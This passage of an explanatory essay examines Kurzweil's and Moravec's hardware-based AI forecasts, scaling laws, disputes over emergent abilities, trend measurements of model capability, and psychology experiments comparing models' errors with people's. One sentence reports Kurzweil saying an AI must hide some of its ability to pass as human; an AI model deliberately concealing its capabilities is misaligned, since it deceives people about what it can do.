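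An appendix to Kurzweil's 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), puts this into equations. Let *V* be the computing power that a unit of money buys, and *W* the world's knowledge of how to build computers. Kurzweil assumes that power is proportional to knowledge, and that knowledge grows in proportion to power:

*V* = *c*₁*W* and d*W*/d*t* = *c*₂*V*

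Together these give d*W*/d*t* = *c*₁*c*₂*W*, which is ordinary exponential growth. Kurzweil then assumes that spending on computers, *N*, also grows exponentially, as *c*₃ times e to the power *c*₄*t*, and that knowledge grows at a rate proportional to *N* times *V*. The growth rate then increases exponentially too. He calls this double exponential growth and says the historical data match it.

Neither curve ever reaches infinity. Kurzweil notes that slightly stronger feedback would produce a curve that does, for instance if knowledge grew at a rate proportional to its own square, but he finds infinite knowledge hard to imagine in a world with finite matter and energy. He uses "singularity" to mean change so fast that unenhanced people can't follow it.

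Kurzweil concludes from the same law that the twenty-first century will bring about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. If the rate doubles every decade, and each decade is counted at the rate it reaches by its end, the ten decades bring 20, 40, 80 and so on up to 10,240 years of progress, a total of 20,460. But there is no agreed unit for a year of progress, so the figure is more precise than the idea behind it. *The Singularity Is Near* has dozens of graphs of exponential trends, but *Review of Kurzweil, ‘The Singularity is Near’*, a post on a discussion forum, objects that he seems to have picked the technologies that fit and left out plenty that don't.

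Kurzweil's best defence is that he forecasts only overall trends. *A singularity q + a* (Kurzweil, 2005) compares technology to a gas. Nobody can predict the path of one molecule, but the laws of thermodynamics predict the behaviour of the whole gas very well. Similarly, he says, nobody can tell which company or chip design will win, but the overall price of computing falls smoothly. Several decades of data support him on computing. The comparison is weaker for "progress" in general, which has no equivalent of temperature or pressure.

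### How Kurzweil reached 2045

In 2001 Kurzweil estimated the computing power of a single brain by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations a second in each connection, which gives 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second. In 2005 he used 10¹⁶, a hundred times Moravec's estimate, for reproducing the function of every brain region, and about 10¹⁹ for simulating every neuron and connection in detail. He put all of humanity at 10²⁶ calculations a second, rounding the world's population up to 10 billion.

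AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015) reconstructs how he got from there to a date:

1. In the early 2030s, $1,000 will buy 10¹⁷ calculations a second.
2. By then the world will spend about a trillion dollars a year on computing, a billion times $1,000.
3. The computers made in one year will therefore add at least 10²⁶ calculations a second, as much as all human brains together.
4. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 alone will buy 10²⁶. A year's new computers will then have a billion times the capacity of humanity.

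Kurzweil places the singularity at the last step, in 2045, and says the expansion of intelligence in the early 2030s will not yet be profound enough. AI Impacts finds no reason for choosing a factor of a billion. If machines equal to all of humanity would cause a profound disruption, the date should be about 2030. If they would not, it is unclear why a billion times as many would. A billion might serve as an upper bound, by which point something disruptive should have happened.

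AI Impacts also points out that Kurzweil counts the computers made in a year when he should count those in use, though this makes little difference if computers last only a few years. The appendix to his book supports the date less well than the main argument does, because it projects that $1,000 will buy the capacity of one human brain around 2023 and that of all human brains only around 2049.

The larger problem is that all these quantities are amounts of arithmetic. The same figure, a billion times humanity's capacity, could describe a vast population of ordinary minds or something that thinks thoughts no person could have.

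### Hardware and software

Kurzweil's forecast depends on software as well as fast hardware. In Edge's *The Singularity* he says that many observers accept the hardware forecast but that the software is more controversial. In 2001 he listed several routes to the software and found copying the human brain the most compelling. He argued that scanners were doubling their resolution every year and that researchers were quickly turning the scans into working models, so the knowledge needed for the software would be available by the time the hardware was. In 2005, when researchers had models of a couple of dozen brain regions, he called it conservative to expect effective models of the whole brain by the mid-2020s. In Big Think's *Ray Kurzweil Explains the Coming Singularity* he gives 2029 as the date for completing this work.

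In a discussion published as *Information Technology Symposium* (2000), the critic Edward Rothstein suggested that the brain might be many orders of magnitude more intricate than Kurzweil thought. Kurzweil replied that it would hardly matter, because an error of a factor of a thousand would delay his forecast by nine years, a factor of a million by seventeen, and a factor of a billion by twenty-six. This is a good answer about hardware, as long as prices keep falling as fast as he expected, but it doesn't help if the missing part is an idea, because progress toward an idea doesn't double every year.

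Paul Allen, a cofounder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves made this point in *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011). They argue that science advances in irregular bursts and that understanding gets harder as it goes deeper, because each new level needs more specialised knowledge and more complicated theories. They call this growing difficulty the complexity brake. In Kurzweil's equations, it would mean dividing the growth rate of knowledge by *W*, the knowledge already gained. The two *W*s would then cancel, and knowledge would grow at a constant rate.

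According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, Allen also argued that human-level software would have to come from a scientific understanding of the brain, from duplicating a brain, or from building something equivalent from scratch. He thought all three were unlikely by 2045. AI Impacts judged that he had not given enough evidence to settle the matter, because nobody had a good measure of progress in brain science or AI.

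### The hardware arrived

In Science Friday's *‘The Singularity Is Nearer,’ Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil* (2024), Kurzweil says that a dollar now buys 135 billion calculations a second. At that rate, $1,000 buys 1.35 × 10¹⁴, slightly above Moravec's estimate for a brain and well within the decade Moravec named. A graphics card for home computers, Nvidia's RTX 5090, also roughly matches his estimate, at about 10¹⁴ calculations a second. It went on sale in January 2025 at a list price of $1,999.

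Memory has grown more slowly than computing speed. Moravec expected the two to keep growing together, as they always had. He assumed one byte for each of the brain's 100 trillion connections, or 100 million megabytes. The Nvidia card has 32,000 megabytes, about 3,000 times less.

Kurzweil's own forecast was too early. He expected $1,000 to buy 10¹⁶ calculations a second by 2020, or by 2023 according to the appendix, but by his 2024 figure it bought about a seventieth of that. In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), he reports that a dollar buys about 11,200 times as much computing as it did when the earlier book came out in 2005, which is a doubling every 16 months. Doubling every year would have given a factor of about 260,000.

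Later estimates of the brain's computing power fall between Moravec's and Kurzweil's. In a 2020 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith compared several ways of estimating it, including scaling up from the retina. He thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ calculations a second would be enough to match the brain's abilities, given the right software, and put the chance of needing more than 10²¹ at under 10%. The table shows when $1,000 would buy each amount if prices fell steadily at the 16-month pace.

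| Estimate for one brain | Calculations a second | When $1,000 buys it |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1974 | 10¹² | about 2014 |
| Moravec, mid-1980s | 10¹³ | about 2018 |
| Moravec, 1998 | 10¹⁴ | about 2023 |
| Carlsmith, 2020 | 10¹⁵ | about 2027 |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | 10¹⁶ | about 2031 |
| Kurzweil, 2005, every neuron in detail | 10¹⁹ | about 2045 |

A millionfold disagreement about the brain's computing power moves the forecast date by about three decades. Kurzweil's reply to Rothstein is therefore still broadly right, although a thousandfold error now shifts the date by about 13 years rather than the nine he gave.

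The slower pace delays Kurzweil's 2045 forecast much more. For $1,000 to buy 10²⁶ calculations a second by then, the computing power it buys would have to double about every seven months from 2023 onwards. If it doubled every 16 months, it would reach that level around 2076. Spending ten times as much on computers would bring that date forward by only four or five years.

### The software came from somewhere else

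Powerful hardware did not produce the software on its own. Vinge (2010), in *The Technological Singularity*, noted that supercomputers had reached a petaflop, or 10¹⁵ calculations a second, and that the hardware side of Moravec's forecast was on track. By Moravec's estimate, such a machine was already ten times as powerful as a brain, yet for years none produced anything close to human-level thought. Moravec could fairly answer that their owners were using them to simulate weather and weapons, and that nobody was trying to produce human-level thought with them.

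Better software eventually came, but with little help from brain scans. By 2024 neuroscientists had mapped the connections in an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons, compared with roughly 86 billion in a human brain. Developers instead trained neural networks, which are loosely inspired by the brain, on enormous amounts of text. Kurzweil had foreseen something like this in 2001 as a lesser possibility, writing that computers would learn to read and then go through all the world's books, magazines and scientific journals. Allen and Greaves were right that brain science would progress slowly, but wrong that software this powerful would require a deep scientific understanding of cognition, which its builders still lack.

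In *The Singularity is Nearer*, Kurzweil presents the history of neural networks as a long wait for hardware. In 1964 Frank Rosenblatt, who had built an early single-layer network, told him that adding layers would overcome its limits. Rosenblatt died in 1971 without testing the idea. Between 1969 and 2016 the amount of computing a dollar buys grew about 2.8 billion times, and networks with many layers became practical. This history supports a weaker version of the premise Kurzweil shares with Moravec: cheaper computing made it possible to try methods that had been impractical, and some of them worked.

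Moravec had also noticed that programmers write instructions by hand for weak computers and rely more on learning as computing power grows. Character readers on 10-MIPS machines used hand-built detectors for parts of letters, while those on 100-MIPS machines learned from examples. He predicted that large factory computers would do the training and that owners would copy the results into cheaper machines. K2-Horizon's largest model also needs far more computation for training than for use. By the usual rule of six calculations per active parameter per token, pretraining took about 2 × 10²⁴ calculations, which would take about 660 years at Moravec's estimate of 10¹⁴ calculations a second for the brain. Producing text at the speed of human speech takes only about 2 × 10¹¹ calculations a second, a five-hundredth of that estimate.

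That last figure shows that fluent language needs far more computation than McCarthy's computers could supply and far less than a whole brain performs. Moravec's explanation would be that most of the brain is busy with seeing and moving, and that language and reasoning are a recent, small addition. The model may also use a method that takes less computation than the human one, or 10¹⁴ may be too high. We can't determine from the arithmetic which of these explanations is right.

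His economic argument turned out to be wrong. Companies have built models on computers costing far more than twenty million dollars, without waiting for a $1,000 computer to match the brain, because millions of customers can share one trained model.

### The order of the flood

AI systems began solving open problems in mathematics before anyone could buy a robot that could reliably tidy an unfamiliar living room. This fits Moravec's map, which places theorem proving in the foothills and hand-eye coordination on a peak.

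Conversation fits Moravec's forecast less well. He placed social interaction with locomotion among the abilities computers would master last, but language models became good at talking with people, at least in writing, while robots were still clumsy. He also expected general reasoning to arrive in the fourth generation of robots, built on a working model of the physical world, but language models learned to reason across many subjects from text, without handling physical objects. It is still disputed whether their symbols have the meaning he thought a body would supply.

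Progress in robotics does not fit well with the idea that computing power sets the pace. Moravec thought a robot with 5,000 MIPS could do almost any simple chore, and that it might arrive by 2010. His more modest forecast of a vacuum cleaner that learns its way around the house and empties itself at a dock came true. The general-purpose robot did not arrive by 2010, even though a home graphics card now has 20,000 times the power he thought it needed. A lack of data is probably part of the reason. People had already written down a great deal of what they know about mathematics and manners, but they had no comparable record of how they use their hands.

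### The dates today

In a March 2025 talk transcribed in *Ray Kurzweil* (2025), Kurzweil repeated his forecasts of artificial general intelligence by 2029 and the singularity in 2045, and called the 2045 date conservative. He also has a public bet that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029, which would require it to pass as human in written conversation. According to The New Republic's *The Machines Are Proving Ray Kurzweil Right—Sort Of*, he now says that to seem human at all, an AI has to hide some of its ability.

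The arithmetic behind Kurzweil's dates has become harder to follow. On Science Friday he said that human-level performance would take "about a trillion" calculations a second, a ten-thousandth of his 2005 figure and the same as Moravec's first guess in 1974. He had just been quoting figures per dollar, so he may have meant a trillion for each dollar. In that case, $1,000 would buy 10¹⁵ calculations a second, which Carlsmith thought was probably enough.

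Kurzweil has also changed his description of what will happen in 2045. In 2005 he described the merging of people with their machines as a precursor to the singularity, which would be the runaway redesign that followed. In his 2024 book, the merger is the singularity. He expects tiny robots in the brain to connect it to computers elsewhere and expand human intelligence a millionfold. He has kept the 2045 date despite the slower fall in prices and the new definition, which suggests that the date no longer depends much on the calculation that produced it.

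Several prominent forecasters now expect human-level AI slightly before Kurzweil does. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, published its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* in November 2026. All the forecasters in the update think AI that can replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. In the same month, Shane Legg, a cofounder of Google DeepMind, put the chance of what he calls minimal AGI before 2028 at more than 50%, and provisionally at 65%, according to Digg. The Free Press Journal reported in October 2026 that his cofounder Demis Hassabis expected AGI within two to three years. Hassabis defines AGI strictly, as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities.

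None of these forecasts depends on the size of the retina. The AI Futures Project relies mainly on an estimate of how much AI already speeds up research at one company. Their agreement with Kurzweil therefore gives his date some support, but that support isn't wholly independent, because Legg has said that Kurzweil's 1999 book helped persuade him.

### The kind of mind they expected

Moravec and Kurzweil both expected the first human-level machines to resemble us because of how they would be made. Moravec thought engineers were retracing the evolution of animal minds about ten million times faster. He called the results "mind children", made in our likeness, and saw them as ourselves in a more potent form. Kurzweil thought engineers would base their designs on the brain, so he wrote in 2001 that the new intelligence would be "derivative of biological design" and that civilisation would remain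 human.

The advantages Moravec and Kurzweil expected at first were mostly matters of degree. A machine that had learned French could pass it on to billions of others in seconds, and its circuits would run millions of times faster than neurons. Kurzweil also imagined a thousand scientists, each a thousand times more intelligent than today's and thinking a thousand times faster. The speed is weak superhumanity in Vinge's sense. "A thousand times more intelligent" would have to mean something other than speed, but Kurzweil explains it only as more calculations.

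Kurzweil does think that the singularity requires more than a larger number of human-level minds. In an October 2024 interview, also in *Ray Kurzweil*, the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis asked him why the singularity should take until 2045 if machines match every human by 2029. Kurzweil answered that having more humans "amplifies us, but it's not the same thing as the singularity". He thinks the singularity comes when people merge with the machines and their own thinking expands.

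Kurzweil expects that as people merge with AI, the biological part of a person's intelligence will stay about the same size while the artificial part keeps doubling. After a millionfold expansion, the original brain would supply about one millionth of the whole. The result might be a larger version of the same person if the artificial part works much as a brain does. But if it works in some unfamiliar way, "enhanced human" would be a poor description, because nearly all of the person's intelligence would work unlike a human's.

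Moravec was less reassuring about the long run. His mind children start out like us but need not stay that way. He thought people might persuade "tame" superintelligences to look after them for a while, but that the future belonged to "wild" ones beyond human constraint. He considered our tools for predicting what the wild ones would be like totally inadequate.

The design of today's systems came neither from the brain, the source Kurzweil had expected, nor from a series of increasingly capable robot animals. Kurzweil still considers these systems human, but for a different reason. In the 2025 talk he said that AI does not come from Mars but "from within humanity", since people made it and it already extends what they can do. But people also made Deep Blue, which did not play chess the way they do.

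## Whether more scale produces sudden new abilities

Moravec's and Kurzweil's arithmetic doesn't settle whether more computing power would bring a new kind of thinking. Some researchers believe that a large enough language model has abilities that smaller ones lack entirely. If so, companies could produce a new kind of thinking just by building bigger models, without anyone designing or predicting it.

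### The smooth curve

During pretraining, developers track a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token. A loss of 2 means that the model typically gives the token that actually comes next a probability of about 14%. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, and found that a simple formula fits their final losses:

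*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*ᵅ + *B*/*D*ᵝ

*N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. *E* is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, since nobody can fully predict what people write. The second term is the loss added by the network's limited size, and the third is the loss added by limited training text. The fitted exponents are about 0.34 for size and 0.28 for data, so a tenfold increase in size or data roughly halves the corresponding term. Researchers call such formulas scaling laws.

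Hoffmann and colleagues used the formula to design a better model than DeepMind's Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. With the same amount of computation, they trained Chinchilla, which had a quarter as many parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Under the formula, this change raises the penalty for size from 0.05 to 0.08 but lowers the penalty for data from 0.25 to 0.16. As expected, Chinchilla predicted text better than Gopher. It also scored 67.6% on a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, compared with Gopher's 60.0%. That was higher than the 63.4% professional forecasters had expected from the best model more than a year later.

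But Chinchilla did worse than Gopher in four of the subjects, including formal logic and college mathematics. The formula predicts the average error over a huge amount of text, and that average can improve steadily while particular abilities stop improving, get worse or improve suddenly.

Better methods usually don't change the shape of the curve either. According to *Fast and Simplex* (2025), most proposed improvements to networks and their training lower the error but leave the exponents about the same.

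### Abilities that seemed to come from nowhere

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not. By this definition, nobody could have predicted the ability by extrapolating from the smaller models' scores. *Emergence* (2025), which follows the idea of emergence across several sciences, notes that Wei, Tay and colleagues borrowed it from the physicist Philip Anderson's essay "More is Different".

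One reported example is arithmetic with two- and three-digit numbers. The smaller versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 got almost every problem wrong, even though some of these models were many times larger than others. At 13 billion parameters, the score rose sharply. Google's LaMDA models showed the same pattern, but their scores rose only at 68 billion parameters, so the ability did not appear at the same size in both model families.

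Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the jumps came from how researchers scored the answers. A sum usually earns credit only if every digit is right. Suppose a problem takes ten steps, the model gets each step right with probability *p*, and one mistake makes the answer wrong. The answer is then right with probability *p*¹⁰.

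| Chance of getting each step right | Average number of steps right | Chance that the whole answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 70% | 7 | 3% |
| 80% | 8 | 11% |
| 90% | 9 | 35% |
| 95% | 9.5 | 60% |
| 99% | 9.9 | 90% |

Suppose an exam uses ten-step problems and gives credit only when every step is right. A model that improves from 80% to 95% accuracy per step gets an average of 1.5 more steps right per problem, but its exam score rises from 11% to 60%. Its smaller predecessors, at 50% and 70% per step, would have seemed unable to do the task. A pass mark can have an even stronger effect. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a hidden score that rises gradually with the logarithm of a model's size. If a test reports only whether that score is above the pass mark, the result jumps straight from 0 to 1.

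Schaeffer and colleagues checked this on GPT-3's arithmetic. When they counted how many digits were wrong instead of marking whole answers right or wrong, most of the suddenness disappeared. They also found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities claimed on a large collection of tests appeared under two scoring methods, both all-or-nothing.

The *p*¹⁰ calculation assumes that the steps are independent and that the model never goes back to correct a mistake. A reasoning model that catches its own mistake, as Raschka's did in the hiker problem, will do better than the figures in the table.

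### Sudden changes that remain

Some jumps remain even when the scoring method changes. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du and colleagues (2024) tested models at many points during training and recorded the probability they gave to the right answer, which can take any value between 0 and 1. This probability stayed flat until the pretraining loss fell below a certain level, and then began to rise. The result weakens the scoring explanation but doesn't refute it. If a question takes ten steps and the model gets each one right with probability *p*, the probability of the right answer is roughly *p*¹⁰, which can stay low for a long time while *p* improves.

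The structure of the network provides a firmer case for sudden new abilities. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval task that a network can't solve without a minimum number of layers, regardless of how the task is scored. But this limit applies only to calculating a single token, so a shallow network may be able to compensate by writing out a chain of thought.

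Other sudden changes happen inside a single network as it trains. In 2022 Power and colleagues at OpenAI trained small networks on arithmetic that wraps around like the hours on a clock, with 97 hours instead of 12. They held back part of the table of answers as a test. One network learned its training examples almost perfectly within 1,000 updates, but it did badly on the rest of the table until close to a million updates, when its score rose to nearly 100%. They called this grokking. The network had first memorised the training answers and much later learned a method that worked for the whole table.

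In 2023, Nanda and colleagues analysed a network that had grokked addition on a 113-hour clock. It represented numbers as positions on circles and added them by rotation. They found that this mechanism had developed gradually while the test score was still poor. The score jumped near the end of training, as the network lost its memorised answers. In this case, the sudden improvement came from a gradual change that the test score did not measure.

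Full language models also go through a sudden change during training. If a text has mentioned Ada Lovelace and "Ada" comes up again, a model can use what followed the first "Ada" to predict "Lovelace". In 2022 Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic found that the circuits that do this, called induction heads, form in a short period early in training. In the same period the model gets much better at using earlier text to predict later text, and its loss curve has a visible bump. Loss is a continuous measure, so all-or-nothing scoring can't explain the bump. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) similarly reports abrupt changes on several continuous measures at once.

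These circuits may underlie some of the disputed abilities. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes Lu and colleagues, who argue that the supposedly emergent abilities are a combination of memory, knowledge of language, and learning from examples in the prompt. Induction heads help with the last of these. But a circuit that forms suddenly during training need not cause a jump in ability between finished models. If every model above a modest size forms the circuit in the first few per cent of its training, all the finished models above that size will have it.

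### Thresholds that matter in practice

A pass-or-fail score is often the right one. For example, a bank transfer with nine of the ten account digits correct goes to the wrong account. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, discusses whether an ability that jumps on a pass-or-fail test should still count as emergent if it improves steadily on a finer one. The finer score is more useful for predicting what the next model will do, but the pass-or-fail score usually matters more for deciding whether to rely on a model.

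OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that the company's agents could complete 23% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own in March 2026 and 46% in October. Suppose such a task takes a researcher three hours, and checking an agent's attempt takes one. Delegating the task then saves time on average only if the agent succeeds more than a third of the time. The agents passed that threshold between March and October, so a sensible researcher would have switched from doing these tasks personally to delegating them. A gradual improvement could therefore change how a whole laboratory works within a few months.

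### A smooth trend, a faster trend and a break

Reasoning models, which first appeared in September 2024, are the best recent test of whether progress comes in leaps. People often describe the same graph of the results differently, as "acceleration", "a jump" or "more of the same".

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, times skilled people on more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* uses these times to estimate the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists the results: about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, 4 minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for the reasoning model o1, 3 hours for GPT-5, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

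The *p*¹⁰ arithmetic is one explanation of this growth. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time has an even chance of finishing a task of 69 steps. At 99.5%, it has an even chance of finishing 138. Halving the error rate doubles the length of task the model has an even chance of finishing, without requiring a new kind of ability.

The doubling has sped up. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. Greenblatt had thought that much larger training runs and far more reinforcement learning might cause a leap in 2025, but found no very large jumps.

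The figures for individual models are rough. METR's range for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the set. METR considers any measurement above 16 hours on that set unreliable. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data and found that errors in the human task times could shift a model's result by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. However, the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

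Epoch AI, a research institute, combines many benchmarks into a single capability index, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Its data up to September 2026 make it possible to separate three findings:

- The trend is smooth if each new record falls close to the same line. Epoch AI finds that the record-setting reasoning models do, from o1-mini in September 2024 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026.
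- The trend is faster if the line gets steeper. Reasoning models gained 14 points a year, while earlier models had gained 6.
- A break is a leap from one line to a higher one. In September 2024 the reasoning line began about 5 points above the older line, which is roughly nine months of progress at the old rate.

So reasoning models brought both a modest jump and a lasting speed-up, and progress since then has been smooth. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found the same combination on three of four measures, all three weighted towards mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers. The fourth, which allows models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. Epoch also points out that companies were expanding reinforcement learning and using more computation on each answer over the same few months, so reasoning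 models were not the only change.

The choice of curve affects the finding. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI fitted two lines that had to meet, so the fit could show a change in slope but not a jump. The best fit put the change in April 2024, with a range that ended in August, before the first reasoning model came out in September. A jump that month might well produce this result, because connected lines can only fit it by bending early. Epoch also didn't test a curve that steepens gradually, so the sharp bend may be partly a product of the method.

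The same ambiguity has come up with newer models. METR found in November 2026 that the scores of Anthropic's models on the company's version of the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz notes that public models alone could suggest a single step up at Claude Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate. The scores of Anthropic's unreleased models make a faster trend the better explanation.

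AI models now break records more often and by smaller margins. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that after GPT-4 lost first place on Epoch's index in February 2024, the lead changed hands 17 times by July 2026, typically after about seven weeks.

All these measures rely mostly on tasks with checkable answers. METR added longer and more open-ended tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still improving exponentially, but when models designed new tests of AI, METR's staff judged none of them useful. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses internal data from OpenAI and Google to argue that agents manage much shorter tasks in real work than METR's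 chart implies, and that the gap is growing.

### Gradual change and differences in kind

A smooth curve is good evidence about the near future. If the last dozen records fell close to a line, the next one probably will too, and a sudden leap far beyond human ability would be surprising. The curve is much weaker evidence about what the systems can do. Loss is averaged over trillions of tokens, most of which don't take much intelligence to predict. If a new ability cut a model's loss from 10 to 0 on one token in a million, the average would fall by 0.00001, which is too small a change to notice.

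A break in the trend also doesn't prove a difference in kind. Reasoning models improved sharply partly because they could write more steps before answering, and if an older model could close the gap by writing more steps, the difference is one of degree. A better test would give an older model far more attempts and much longer drafts, and see whether it catches up with its successor. If it never did, however much it wrote, that would be evidence that the newer model can do things the older one can't, even if both fell on the same straight trend line.

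Human evolution is the obvious precedent. Three million years ago our ancestors had brains not much larger than a chimpanzee's, and ours are about three times that size. The growth took well over a hundred thousand generations, and each generation must have been about as clever as the one before. Yet people can learn geometry, and as far as anyone knows, chimpanzees can't, however long they have. A graph of brain size over that period would not show when our ancestors became able to learn it.

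## Whether models succeed and fail as people do

Psychologists study mistakes because a wrong answer often shows how someone reached it. Matching correct answers on two exam papers tell a teacher little, but matching odd mistakes suggest that one pupil copied from the other or that both learned the same faulty method. In recent years, psychologists have given language models many of the experiments they give to people and compared which problems each gets wrong.

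### Believable conclusions

Belief bias is people's tendency to accept an argument because they believe its conclusion. For example, one argument is that everything with an engine needs oil, and cars need oil, so cars have engines. Another is that all insects need oxygen, and mice need oxygen, so mice are insects. Both are invalid for the same reason, but people accept the one about cars much more readily because its conclusion is true. In a 1983 experiment by Jonathan Evans and colleagues, people accepted invalid arguments with believable conclusions about 90% of the time.

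Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues tested five models, including Chinchilla and GPT-3.5, for the same bias in *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (2022). They wrote problems that the models could not have read before, and in 2023 they also tested 985 people. People and models both judged arguments more accurately when logic and belief agreed. Even among arguments of the same type, the models tended to fail on the ones that people often got wrong. The models were also less confident on problems that took people longer.

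The same experiments included the Wason selection task, a puzzle about four cards showing D, F, 3 and 7. The rule is that a card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other, and the solver picks the cards that could prove it false. These are the D and the 7, since a 7 with a D on its back would break the rule. Most people pick the D and the 3, the two cards the rule mentions. They do better when the rule is about something familiar, such as the legal drinking age, and so did the models. But the models made different mistakes from people, picking the two mentioned cards less often and more often choosing a card like the F, which can't break the rule. Lampinen and colleagues caution that these errors depended somewhat on how they scored the answers.

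Other researchers have since found the bias in more kinds of inference (*How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, 2025). But it has almost disappeared in the best models. In *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025), Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh gave 160 arguments to 14 models. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged 99.6% of them correctly, and was only 0.9 percentage points more accurate when logic and belief agreed than when they conflicted. For the much smaller Llama 3.2 3B, that gap was 46.9 points.

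That second figure is misleading. Poddar and colleagues counted nonsense arguments, about "blargs" and "zimons", as unbelievable, so most of the arguments in which logic and belief "agreed" were invalid. By their published counts, a program that always answered "incorrect" would show a bias of about 52 points, even though belief had no effect on its answers. Llama 3.2 3B answered "incorrect" more than 90% of the time. The result for Gemini is more reliable, because a model that gets nearly everything right can show little bias.

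Poddar and colleagues wonder whether such models are becoming formal logic engines instead of human-like reasoners. But a trained logician with a pencil would also get nearly all 160 right, so the best models may still resemble a careful expert, even though they no longer resemble the average volunteer in a psychology experiment.

### A model built to predict people

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, trained a model called Centaur on human choices. They turned 160 psychology experiments, covering 60,092 participants and about 10.7 million choices, into text and used it to fine-tune Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. Fine-tuning means giving a finished model further training on narrower material. In many of the experiments, a person chooses repeatedly between options such as slot machines and learns which pays better. Centaur predicts each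 choice from the instructions and everything the person has done so far.

Binz and colleagues left a tenth of the participants out of the training data. Centaur typically gave a probability of 64% to each choice these people made. Llama without the extra training gave 56%, and psychologists' own models, each built for a particular kind of task, gave 57%. Centaur predicted choices better than the specialised models in all but one experiment. Its training data included a game about spaceships hunting for treasure, and it also predicted people's choices when the story was changed to magic carpets.

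Critics then looked for things Centaur could do that people can't. Most people can repeat about seven digits after hearing them once. Bowers (2025), a psychologist, reported that Centaur sometimes repeated 256 digits perfectly and could respond accurately in one millisecond when asked. Pirolli (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, described Centaur as a step towards a model of "behavior sans cognition".

Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested whether Centaur needed to understand the task. They used the four tasks on which it predicted people best. Centaur still beat the specialised models on all four without the instructions, and on two when given only the person's earlier choices. When Liu and Ding replaced the instructions with an order to output the letter J every time, it still predicted human choices fairly well. They conclude that Centaur relies on superficial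 patterns, such as how often people repeat their last choice.

The deletions support that conclusion better than the false order does. Centaur is meant to predict what a person will do, and the text after the order still showed the participant pressing other keys. A sensible human observer would also have concluded that the participant was ignoring the order. Centaur did predict best with the original instructions, so it made some use of them.

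A harder test is to let the model play alone, with only its own past choices as history. Repeating the last choice is a rule that predicts most people quite well, but a player who followed it would never switch. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, had Centaur play a game with two slot machines. One paid out 80% of the time and the other 20%, and these odds swapped after 50 turns. People notice such a swap within a few turns, but in some runs Centaur stayed with the same machine to the end. Plain Llama, which predicts people less well, adapted better. On a card-sorting test that was not in its training data, Centaur also made far more errors than people do when the rule changed.

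The two teams disagree about how Centaur plays a game that both ran. People playing it try unfamiliar machines more often when they have many turns left to benefit from what they learn. Binz and colleagues report that Centaur explored much as people do and scored about the same, averaging 54.1 points to their 52.8. Namazova and colleagues found that the number of turns left did not affect Centaur's choices the way it affects people's. The teams used different measures, and a player can match people's average score without exploring when they would.

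### Everyday judgements

*CogGym* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared people with 50 models that had no such special training, all released between April 2024 and April 2026. It used 258 experiments from 100 published papers on everyday reasoning, such as judging how much blame someone deserves, what another person wants, or how objects will move. Many of these questions have no correct answer, so the test measures whether a model answers as people do.

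For each experiment, Wu and colleagues calculated R², the share of the variation in people's average answers that a model's average answers account for, with 1 being a perfect match. The table compares the best models' results with how well the answers of one half of the human participants match those of the other half.

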